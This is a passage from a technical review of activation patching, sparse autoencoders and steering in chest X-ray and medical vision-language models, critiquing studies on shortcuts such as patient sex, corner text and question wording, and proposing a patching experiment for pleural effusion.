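None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which is to change the information about a patient characteristic inside a finished diagnostic model and then run the model's own remaining layers with every weight fixed. Sharma, like Kim and colleagues, trained new classifiers after each removal, while ShorT and the prostate study retrained the encoder as well. Glocker and colleagues inspected a disease model's embeddings and scores without changing them.

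To test whether a model uses sex to predict effusion, a team could assemble pairs of X-rays from a man and a woman who match on age, amount of fluid, chest drains, position and scanner. The average difference between their embeddings (woman minus man), $\Delta$, shows how the model represents sex when little else differs. Adding $\Delta$ to an embedding changes the effusion logit by $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is the final layer's weights. If this change were 0.3, a man's predicted probability of effusion would rise from 50% to 57%. The calculation takes no retraining, and nonlinear traces of sex in the embedding don't affect it.

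A value of zero would show only that the final layer doesn't use the sex direction. To test earlier layers, the team would move each patient's activations along that direction to the partner's position and let the later layers run as usual. Making the same change along directions from shuffled labels would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the activations, and patching the whole layer would guard against the subspace illusion. Since later layers can use information that one direction misses, a null result would need support from edited X-rays or a nonlinear intervention. For each group, the report should give the change in logits and the share of patients who cross the hospital's threshold, alongside the AUROC.

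Age needs an additional comparison because some signs of age may also be signs of the disease. The team could set every patient to the same position along the age direction, then measure the fixed model's accuracy both in the hospital's ordinary patients and in a group whose diseased and healthy patients are matched for age. If age is a shortcut, accuracy should fall in the first group and stay the same or rise slightly in the second, where age only adds noise to the scores. If the age direction also carries signs of the disease, accuracy should fall in both groups. Because the classifier is fixed, it can't relearn the lost signal, so this test should be more sensitive than Sharma's.

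A negative result would be credible only if the same experiment had detected a known shortcut. Models trained on Brown and colleagues' biased and balanced data would be a good test. Some biased and balanced models encode age equally strongly, so an intervention that measures the use of age should have a much larger effect in the biased ones.

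## Does activation patching carry over from text to images?

Activation patching is easy to set up in text. In the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher can replace one name with another of the same length and leave the rest of the sentence in place, so each activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other.

In an X-ray, by contrast, fluid at the base of the left lung covers many patches and hides part of the diaphragm, so no single small change removes it. Anatomy also rarely lines up between images. RAD-DINO divides an X-ray into 37 × 37 patches, so if the image covers 37 cm of the patient, each patch is 1 cm wide. If another patient stands 2 cm further to the left, the token at a position that showed lung in the first X-ray may show heart in the second, and patching it copies information about the wrong anatomy. Attention also spreads evidence of the fluid to tokens far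 from it.

The patching step needs no change, since a vision transformer has the same kinds of attention heads and MLPs as a language model. Most of the work on images has gone into finding a good pair of inputs.

### From noise to edited photographs

In an early attempt, Palit and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a vision-language model. They added random noise to its image embeddings and restored activations in the MLPs of its decoder. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. The model had to choose which of two answers matched the image.

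They patched the tokens of the question instead of those of the image. The question is the same in both runs, so its tokens line up even though the animals in the two images don't. This shows where visual information reaches the part of the model that processes text, but it shows little about how the image encoder extracted that information.

With these pairs, MLPs in the middle layers had large effects, but with noise only the last MLP layers stood out. Golovanevsky and colleagues distrust the noise result partly because studies of language models also point to the middle layers. That is a weak argument, since BLIP might work differently. Their better evidence comes from a third kind of pair, in which an image generator repainted one element of a photograph. These pairs gave nearly the same pattern as the pairs of separate photographs. Neither the mismatched backgrounds in the separate photographs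 nor the artefacts in the repainted ones, such as extra fingers, are likely to explain a pattern that appears with both.

The case for tolerating mismatched backgrounds in activation patching rests on earlier work, which found that vision transformers recognise objects in varied surroundings. That finding may not hold for a chest X-ray model, because the network trained by Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most parts of the image.

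In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) changed one property of an object at a time, such as its color from red to green. One tool outlined the object and another repainted only that region. They inspected the edited images by eye and discarded about 10%. Because the rest of the picture stayed in place, they could patch the image tokens of the edited region directly. In two vision-language models, information about objects mattered most in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relationships in layers 9 to 15.

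They kept a pair only if the model answered correctly on the original image and incorrectly on the edited one. This guarantees an effect to trace, but the rule would be risky for medical models. If a model detects an effusion from the chest drain, removing the fluid from the image doesn't change its answer, so the rule would discard the patients a hospital most needs to know about.

Researchers can also keep the image fixed and change only the text. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, did this with LLaVA, which agreed with 78% of absurd statements such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". Patching in activations from a run with a correct answer fixed about 23% of the errors. Thube traces the largest effects to cross-attention layers, which is puzzling because LLaVA combines image and text through self-attention. The controls are more useful than this result.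 Thube patched in activations from unrelated runs and also used a self-patch, which puts a run's own activations back and should change nothing.

### Circuits in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that a vision transformer uses to recognise an object. Their method, Vi-CD, pairs a photograph of an object, such as a zebra, with a corrupted version in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background.

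Vi-CD treats each connection between two components as something it can patch separately. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the tokens when the model processes image $x$, then a later component $v$ receives

$$\sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The method goes through the connections in turn and drops each one whose removal barely changes the logit for "zebra". A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has about 2,000 connections in their simplified version of the network.

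In Vi-CD, a circuit is faithful if the model still classifies correctly when only the circuit carries clean activations. On a transformer trained on everyday photographs, Vi-CD's circuits had almost perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the model's connections. The best gradient-based approximation needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

This accuracy was measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured "zebra" for every image would also score well. A steering experiment is more convincing. Words pasted onto a photograph can mislead OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the team searched for the circuits behind these errors. When they suppressed the relevant directions within those circuits, the success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.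 Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

Repeated searches for the same class found circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 would have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between circuits to redundancy in the model.

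Vi-CD can miss shortcuts that rely on the background, because its corrupted image keeps the original background. A connection that carries only background information has nearly the same activation in both runs, so the method drops it. Żukowska and colleagues kept the background deliberately, to find how the model recognises the object itself. If the corrupted image were an X-ray with the fluid painted out, the same procedure would miss a connection that carries only the left–right marker. Finding that connection would require a second pair of X-rays that differ in the marker.

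### Counting squares

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) avoided the alignment problem by drawing their own images. They placed black squares and rectangles on an empty background so that each square filled exactly one patch of a vision transformer and each rectangle filled three. They made 100 images for each count from 1 to 10 and fine-tuned a 12-layer transformer on three quarters of them until it counted the objects correctly in every training and test image.

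In their main example, the clean image contains a square and a rectangle, so the right answer is 2. The corrupted image contains only the square, so the answer is 1. They patched one layer at a time and recorded the difference between the logits for "2" and "1":

- *The rectangle.* Moving its tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Moving the empty tokens from the same positions in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1, again only in early layers.
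- *The square.* This object is the same in both images, so patching it might be expected to do nothing. In the middle layers, however, moving its token from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1.
- *The CLS token.* Patching it changed the answer in both directions, but only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. The results disagree with patching in both directions.

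| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

They tentatively attribute this to attention still moving information in the middle layers. Object tokens hold partial information about the count, which later layers read and write into the CLS token. Patching the CLS token at this stage has no effect because the later layers keep adding information from the object tokens, which still come from the other image. By the final layers the transfer is complete, and the model no longer reads the count from the object tokens, even though they now contain it.

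Part of this disagreement follows from the architecture. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so patching an object token after the last layer cannot change the answer, however well a probe can read that token. The experiment adds the finding that the object tokens lose their influence some layers earlier.

The finding that middle-layer object tokens matter despite poor probe results is less certain than it seems. Each probe had to learn to separate ten classes using 768 activations from only 750 training images, with one randomly chosen token per image. A probe trained on more data, or a nonlinear one, might have done much better.

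Tests with more objects support the idea that these tokens carry partial information. Huang and Chang took an image of a rectangle and two squares, removed the squares, and patched in the rectangle's tokens from the original. The model's answer rose from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers but never reached 3. When the original had three squares, the same patch again raised the answer only to 2. Also patching in one square's token raised it to 3 in two layers, but patching in the tokens of two squares never restored the correct answer of 4. The patched tokens seem to indicate that there are more objects, but not exactly how many. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

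*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model given text puzzles. Changing one direction in layer 8 had a much larger effect than changing any of 100 random directions. Yet that direction distinguished two types of puzzle with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The direction may encode something other than puzzle type, so the counting study is stronger evidence.

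For the effusion classifier, a probe on the CLS token halfway through the network might detect fluid almost perfectly even though patching that token there doesn't change the prediction. Patching a token over the healthy right lung might change the prediction, because attention has already moved evidence there from the left lung. So, as with CAAP's maps, a patching effect doesn't establish where the disease is.

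### Choosing a clean and a corrupted scan

Nobody can draw a lung on a grid, so medical researchers have to choose between imperfect pairs.

| Corrupted input | What stays the same | What may change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of another patient | Only what the team has matched | Anatomy, position, scanner, other illnesses |
| Same X-ray with added noise | The patient and the scanner | Every visible structure at once |
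| Same X-ray with the fluid painted out | Most of the image outside the edited area | Texture of the filled area; effects of the fluid elsewhere in the chest |
| Generated counterfactual | Ideally, everything except the fluid | Sex, race, age, view, medical devices |
| Another X-ray of the same patient | Sex, race, most of the skeleton | Position, depth of breath, drains, other findings |
| Simulated scan | Everything except the chosen effect | Nothing, but real scans may be different |

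Noise is the easiest to rule out, because no patient has an X-ray like that.

Painting out the fluid is more promising, but the software has to invent the lung and diaphragm behind it. A large effusion can also push the heart and windpipe to the other side. If they stay displaced after the fluid is painted out, the corrupted X-ray still contains evidence of an effusion.

#### Counterfactual generators

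A counterfactual generator describes an X-ray $x$ as the result of a few listed properties $c$, such as age, sex and effusion, and a remainder $u$ that covers everything else about the patient:

$$x = f(c, u)$$

It estimates $u$ from the real X-ray, changes the effusion setting in $c$, and computes a new image with the same $u$. It can therefore change the whole chest, which a mask prevents.

In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a generator of this kind for chest X-rays, with pleural effusion as the disease. They found that a generator can return an image with little relevant change despite the new setting. Additional training, guided by classifiers that predicted each property from the edited image, raised the AUROC for the requested effusion status by 0.258, to 0.982. But they measured this with the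 same classifiers that had guided the training, so the gain may partly reflect the generator being fitted to those classifiers.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared that design, a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), with two others and their own generator, RadCF. They tried to change only the effusion with each one, then checked the results with separate classifiers.

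| Generator | Effusion status as requested | Sex unchanged | View unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 99.7% |

The HVAE nearly always changed the effusion but often changed the apparent sex too. In a patching experiment, an attention head that carries only the patient's sex could then appear to carry information about the effusion. RadCF kept sex much more stable but failed to change the effusion in about a third of cases. Some failures may be classifier errors.

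Editing an X-ray can also alter signs of the patient's race and age. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) tested several editors by predicting race from the edited X-rays and checking the predictions against patient records. The AUROC was 0.996 for real X-rays but 0.803 for those edited by RadEdit, even though RadEdit had masks to limit its changes. The correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.89 to 0.48. With their own editor, InstructX2X, the figures were 0.977 and 0.83.

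*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes attribute amplification, in which turning up a generator's single control for edit strength can also exaggerate properties that should stay fixed. It proposes a separate control for each group of properties.

The counterfactual also depends on which causal links the generator assumes. Xing and colleagues point out that patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so technicians more often X-ray them lying down. A generator that includes this link may change the view when it removes the fluid. That is sensible for estimating how the patient's X-ray would have looked without the disease, but a patching pair should keep the view fixed, because the view is a likely shortcut. The assumed links can also be wrong. When *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reversed the true direction of cause and effect in its model, the counterfactuals got worse.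 For X-rays, nobody knows the true causal relations well enough to check the assumed ones.

Generators can still be useful for testing a whole classifier. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between view and effusion. When they used a generator to change the view in the X-rays, 11% of the least biased classifier's predictions changed, compared with 47% of the most biased classifier's.

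Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) got a less clear result in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*. They generated 16 versions of each X-ray with different combinations of age and sex. An effusion classifier with no deliberately added bias changed its decision on 14.3% of them, compared with 15.8% for the most strongly sex-biased classifier and 17.4% for the most strongly age-biased one. Much of the 14.3% could come from the generator's errors, or the first classifier may really be sensitive to age and sex. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers recommend validating the generator separately.

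Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another. Their method starts with a brain scan or skin photograph that a classifier labelled healthy. It moves a small area of the image towards pixel values that were important to the classifier in a diseased image, until the prediction changes. The rest of the image is unchanged, apart from some smoothing at the edges. But they acknowledge that the edit may not look like disease, so patching between the original and edited images could trace how the network processes odd pixels rather than signs of disease.

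#### Repeat scans

Two real X-rays of the same patient, one with an effusion and one without, contain no generator artefacts. But the fluid often disappears because a doctor has drained it, so the later X-ray may show a drain.

Min and colleagues trained InstructX2X on pairs of repeat X-rays, which rarely differ in only one way. They kept only frontal X-rays taken from the same direction, aligned each pair by rotating, scaling and shifting one image, and discarded poor matches. The remaining 21,957 pairs still had an average of 1.33 documented changes each, such as a finding appearing or disappearing. This kind of alignment also can't correct for a deeper breath, which lowers the diaphragm and changes the shape of the lungs. Repeat X-rays are therefore better as a check on edited pairs than as a replacement for them.

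#### Scans with a known bias

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) made 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming an average brain. A deformation in a region on the left side represented the disease. A second deformation served as a shortcut and appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones.

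They generated the same simulated people in three versions: without the shortcut, with it near the disease, and with it on the opposite side of the brain. They trained the same network on each version with the same random starts. The shortcut widened the gap in detection rates between people with and without the second deformation by 22.1 percentage points when it was near the disease and by 17.4 when it was on the opposite side. The gap in false positive rates widened by 20.3 and 11.9 points, respectively. Because nothing else differed, the shortcut must have caused these changes.

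Stanley and colleagues examined the networks with saliency maps, but their simulated scans would also suit patching. A researcher could add or remove the second deformation in one simulated person and patch between the two versions. The effect should be large in networks trained with the shortcut and much smaller in those trained without it. That result would show that patching can detect a known dependence, but real scans contain textures, devices and scanner differences that are missing from scans made by deforming an average brain.

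### A patching experiment for pleural effusion

A team could combine these methods to study the transformer version of the effusion classifier:

1. Select several hundred X-rays that show fluid on the left side but no drain, all taken from the same view.
2. Remove the fluid with an editor that keeps age, sex, view and devices fixed. Also add fluid to X-rays of healthy patients, so that the results do not depend only on removal.
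3. Run each original X-ray through the editor without requesting any change, and use this copy as the other half of the pair. Both images then contain the editor's general artefacts. Xing and colleagues found that a poorly adapted generator distorted the area around the lungs even when they had requested no change.
4. Ask radiologists who don't know which images are edited to check the fluid. Use separate classifiers to check sex, age, view and devices. Discard the failures and report how many there were.
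5. Keep pairs even if the classifier's decision stays the same. If the two logits are almost equal, report the raw change after patching instead of the recovery ratio.
6. Patch groups of tokens at every layer, in both directions: those over the fluid, those over the rest of the image, and the CLS token. Then patch individual attention heads in the layers where the effects change.

Step 6 uses groups because the evidence may spread over many tokens, as in the counting study. Suppose that restoring clean activations in the corrupted run gives these invented average recoveries:

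| Tokens | After layer 2 | After layer 7 | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the fluid | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Rest of the image | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| CLS | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The evidence would start in the tokens over the fluid, spread across the image by layer 7, and reach the CLS token by layer 11. The heads that move it to the CLS token between layers 7 and 11 would be the most worth testing.

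Several controls would show whether the effects are due to fluid. Patching an image's own activations back into it should leave the logit unchanged, and patching in activations from an unrelated patient without an effusion should not raise it much. Repainting a healthy area of the same size would show how strongly the classifier responds to repainting alone.

The team also needs the second set of pairs, which differ only in the drain. Xing and colleagues' generator can remove medical devices, but it produced the requested device status in only 72.9% of cases, so radiologists would have to check these images too.

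Finally, the team should repeat the most important patches on pairs of real X-rays from the same patient in which radiologists find no change except the fluid and neither image shows a drain. There would be few such pairs. Their tokens would not line up exactly, so the comparison would work best for the CLS token and whole attention heads. A head that has a large effect with edited X-rays and almost none with real ones is probably responding to traces left by the editing.

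## Have interventions inside medical models located real faults?

The patching experiment for pleural effusion is only a proposal, but several teams have already intervened inside medical models and reported finding the source of a fault. If the fault were a classifier's reliance on text printed in the corner of an X-ray, for example, a team would need to show that the text changes a particular component's activations, that those changes alter the diagnosis, and that correcting the component removes errors on patients who were not part of the search. None of the studies below does all of this for a fault that arises in ordinary use. CRAFT, a method for vision-language models, comes closest, but its evidence is from errors that the researchers provoked.

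### An attention head that looks at corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for attention heads that respond to the text that hospital systems print on X-rays. They ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through a 144-head vision transformer trained only on everyday photographs, and measured how much attention the CLS token gave to each patch. One head in layer 8 stood out. On the first X-ray they examined, it gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch of text in the top-left corner. No other head gave more than 12.4% to any one patch.

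For each X-ray, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in that corner by its average attention to the central patches, used as a stand-in for the lungs. The ratio was above 2 in 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%). In those 123, the corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, compared with under 5% if attention were spread equally. The same head's ratio was above 2 in 79% of 200 X-rays from the NIH, and two other transformers had similar heads.

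To test whether the text was the cause, they first covered the corner with a grey square, but the square itself drew the head's attention. They then inpainted the corner, filling it with texture from the surrounding area. The head's attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in the 123 affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others (0.99-fold). This is good evidence that something in the corner, most likely the text, draws the head's attention. The rise in lung attention adds little to that, because any attention the corner loses has to go elsewhere.

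Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested the effect on diagnosis separately, by setting the output of the same head to zero in a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned on CheXpert. The predicted label changed in 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.340). A second classifier, fine-tuned to detect pneumonia, also showed no significant difference. When they zeroed three heads in the first classifier, the label changed in 9.8% of the affected X-rays and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532).

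Editing the image showed that the text affects the head's attention, but ablation gave no sign that the head passes information about the text to the diagnosis. The paper's explanation is that so many components encode the text that removing three makes no difference. It concludes that no test of the model's output can detect a "causally verified annotation-reading circuit".

### What a null ablation can mean

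The result could reflect redundancy, as with the backup heads in GPT-2, but it would be the same if the head had no influence on the diagnosis or if the classifier did not use the text at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) reports a similar result after fine-tuning a transformer to locate a signal in artificial spectrograms (images of sound frequencies over time) that also contained titles and axis labels. Some early heads attended to text or edges irrelevant to the task. Zeroing single heads in the first three layers raised the error by only 0.11% on average, compared with 0.34% in layer 6. Bahador notes that other heads might compensate for the early ones, or that the early ones might detect things that matter little to the prediction.

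Several details of the X-ray study make redundancy harder to infer:

- *The network.* The attention measurements come from the network trained on photographs, while the ablations used classifiers that other people had fine-tuned. The head may still attend to text there, since it hardly changed when Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned the original network on 200 X-rays, but they needed to check this in the classifiers themselves.
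- *The extra heads.* They chose the other two heads because their attention was unusually concentrated, and present no evidence that either one attends to corner text. Zeroing them may not have removed any information about the text.
- *The sample.* The figures of 4.9% and 5.2% correspond to six X-rays and four. The usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +6 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

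The p-value is for whether the effect of ablating the head differs between X-rays with and without strong attention to the corner. It doesn't test whether ablation changes diagnoses, which it did in 10 of the 200 X-rays. Ablating randomly chosen heads would show whether 10 changes is more than one would expect from removing any head.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi didn't measure whether inpainting the text changes the diagnosis, which is the most useful missing measurement. They had the inpainted X-rays and the classifiers, so they only needed to run the X-rays through the classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray with text a pneumonia logit of 1.5. If the logit is still 1.5 without the text, the classifier doesn't use the text on this X-ray, and there is no need to invoke redundancy.

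If the logit instead falls to 0.5, the text affects it, and the team can use activation patching to test the head. They would run the inpainted X-ray again, replacing the head's output with its output from the original X-ray.

| Effect of inpainting the text | Effect of restoring the head's original output | Most likely explanation of the null ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | The classifier does not use the text |
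| Logit falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | Logit returns to about 1.5 | The head carries the text's influence, but others can replace it |
| Logit falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | Logit stays at about 0.5 | The text acts through other components, or the head works only together with others |

In the last case, the team would restore groups of heads until the logit recovered. As with patient characteristics, a null result would be credible only if the method had first worked on a known shortcut, such as a printed code that predicts the disease in a classifier's training X-rays.

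The same gap weakens the claim that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned every layer on 200 X-rays, the share of affected X-rays rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images, while the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head mostly kept an attention pattern learned from photographs, which could make it easy for a classifier to pick up a shortcut but doesn't show that one did.

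### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head may carry many kinds of information, so some teams look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, and each of its entries is called a feature. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in the activations. If an X-ray activates only an effusion feature at strength 3 and a pacemaker feature at strength 5, the reconstruction is

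$$\hat{h} = 3\,d_{\text{effusion}} + 5\,d_{\text{pacemaker}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A common training objective is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The method assumes that a layer with 768 numbers can store far more than 768 properties if only a few are present in any one image.

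Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder needs no labels and may reveal a property that nobody thought to test, such as a printed code. But someone must then interpret each feature, and showing that the model uses a feature still requires an intervention, such as changing $f_i$, decoding the result and running the later layers on it.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to identify and name the features inside a chest X-ray model. The team trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on RAD-DINO's CLS token. On average, 13.6 features were active per X-ray, and together they reproduced 84.3% of the token's variance. To name each feature, the team gave a language model the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activated it most. The named features included right-sided pleural effusion, pacemakers and piercings.

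They then edited two features, one for pacemakers and one for an enlarged heart. They set each feature to a high value, decoded the result into a new CLS token, and passed that token to a separate image generator trained to draw X-rays from such tokens. The generated X-ray gained a pacemaker or a larger heart, and setting the feature back to zero removed the change.

The pictures suggest that both features are named correctly. But the team had picked the two features by looking at the X-rays that activated them most, and it reports only example images, with no success rate. The team also didn't run the edited tokens through a diagnostic model. The experiment tests how a feature affects a generated picture, so it can't locate a fault in a diagnosis.

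### A feature that responds to the wording of a question

The vision-language model MedGemma can change its answer when someone rephrases the question, a fault that occurs without being deliberately induced. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that this happened for 14.6% of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays.

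They collected 158 separate cases in which rewording flipped the answer, and examined layer 17 with a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on the general-purpose version of the model. One case was an X-ray with two versions of the same question:

| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for "yes" over "no" | 8.75 | −0.625 |
| Activation of feature 3818 | 0 | 268 |

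To test whether the feature caused the change, they ran the second question again and removed the feature's extra contribution from the activations. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, so the answer changed back to "yes". The recovery was

$$\frac{2.0 - (-0.625)}{8.75 - (-0.625)} = \frac{2.625}{9.375} = 0.28$$

This tests whether the feature affects the answer, and in this case it does. The remaining 72% of the shift must have come from elsewhere.

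The comparison with other features is less helpful. Patching ten random features recovered 8% on average, but Sadanandan and Behzadan drew them from features that barely differed between the two questions. Patching such features should do almost nothing, so the 8% may reflect disturbance from the procedure itself. A fairer control would move the activations the same distance in a random direction, or patch other features that changed just as much.

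It is also unclear what the feature responds to. On one X-ray, it was active for questions about whether a pneumothorax was present (344.5 on average) and inactive for questions about ruling one out. The paper concludes that the feature distinguishes between these two kinds of question. But in the patched case, both questions ask whether fluid is present, and the feature was at 0 for one and 268 for the other, so it must detect something narrower than that distinction.

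One patched case also can't show how common this mechanism is. The feature changed in only three of the 30 question pairs that the model answered consistently. Estimating how common the mechanism is would also require the share of the 158 flipped cases in which the feature changes, and the average recovery from patching all 158. The paper calls the analysis a case study and acknowledges that it patched only one case.

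#### The fine-tuning that followed

Because the feature was in layer 17, the researchers fine-tuned layers 15 to 19 with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's existing weights. The training loss penalised wrong answers as well as different answers to two versions of a question. The penalty for wrong answers was necessary because a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "yes" to everything.

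Fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that flipped when a question was reworded from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference well within chance. On 250 questions from PadChest, which had supplied none of the training data, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

This looks like a fault located, repaired and checked on new patients, but another experiment by the same pair suggests that the location contributed little. They fine-tuned different groups of layers and measured how far the margin moved when the wording changed:

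| Layers fine-tuned | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

All three versions eliminated flips on this set of questions. Changing the early layers worked best, although the feature is in layer 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that this stops the sensitivity to wording before it develops. They may be right, but a team could have chosen those layers by trying several groups, without knowing about feature 3818. The repair is evidence that the training loss works. Showing that the feature caused the flips would take a further result, such as the flips returning when the feature's old activations are restored in the repaired model.

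### Steering a model that writes reports

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tested interventions on its features at a much larger scale. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's middle layer and had a language model describe each feature.

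Bouzid and colleagues scored each feature's description by whether a language model could use it to predict when the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 out of 1, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The high-scoring features included pleural effusion, the placement or removal of chest tubes, and the word "however". Bouzid and colleagues also cite a 2024 autoencoder for a pathology model, whose developers checked several tissue features qualitatively.

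They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations of every token while it wrote the report:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i, \qquad \alpha = 10 \text{ or } -10$$

A positive $\alpha$ should add the concept to the report, and a negative one should remove it. The experiment tested this on 7,906 X-ray studies, using a selection of clearly described features. A language model judged whether the intended content had changed and whether anything else had.

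Steering a feature rarely changed only the intended content of a report. Steering the most successful feature did so in 11.3% of reports. Steering the pleural effusion feature changed the intended content and something else in 27.4%. For several features, steering changed more than half of the reports in unintended ways and had almost no intended effect. Across all the features, about 35% of reports didn't change.

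Some side effects would matter to a patient. One feature supposedly represented telephoning a doctor about a finding, but in one example steering it added a small right pneumothorax and a left effusion to the report. Other side effects are less serious than the totals imply. The judge's scores ran from 0 to 1, and the team counted scores as low as 0.1 as a change. A vague report becoming more specific also counted as a large unintended change. The success rate may be too low, because steering towards effusion can't add anything to a report that already describes effusions on both sides.

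This experiment tests whether changing a feature changes the report, and for some features it does. But making the same large change to every token's activations is very different from what happens when the model processes an X-ray. Pushing activations along a direction can change the report even if the model makes little use of that direction at normal strength. To find a fault, one would start with reports that contain an error, such as an invented effusion, and reduce only the features that were unusually active. Bouzid and colleagues did not set out to correct errors, and they describe their results as early insights with mixed success.

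### CRAFT: misleading text and hidden evidence

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of error in medical vision-language models. In the first, a misleading sentence causes the model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly from the image. In the second, the model gives a definite answer when the correct answer is "unknown" because the relevant part of the image is hidden.

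Their search for the heads behind the first fault works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly, and add a sentence that asserts the wrong answer. Measure the margin $\delta = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, which is positive if the model prefers the wrong answer.
2. Run the model on the same image and question without the misleading sentence, and save the activations.
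3. Run the misleading version again, replacing the activations of one layer with the saved ones at eight tokens around the answer. Repeat this for every layer $l$ and calculate

$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{misled}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{clean}}|$$

4. In the layers with high scores, suppress one attention head at a time. Keep the heads whose suppression lowers $\delta$ a lot under misleading text but costs little accuracy without it.
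5. Suppress all the chosen heads together and test the model on questions held out from the search.

For example, if the margin is −3 without the misleading sentence, +1 with it, and −2 after patching a layer, the sentence's effect falls from 4 to 1. The score is the reduction, 4 − 1 = 3, or three quarters of the original effect. Patching locates only the layers, and ablation then selects the heads.

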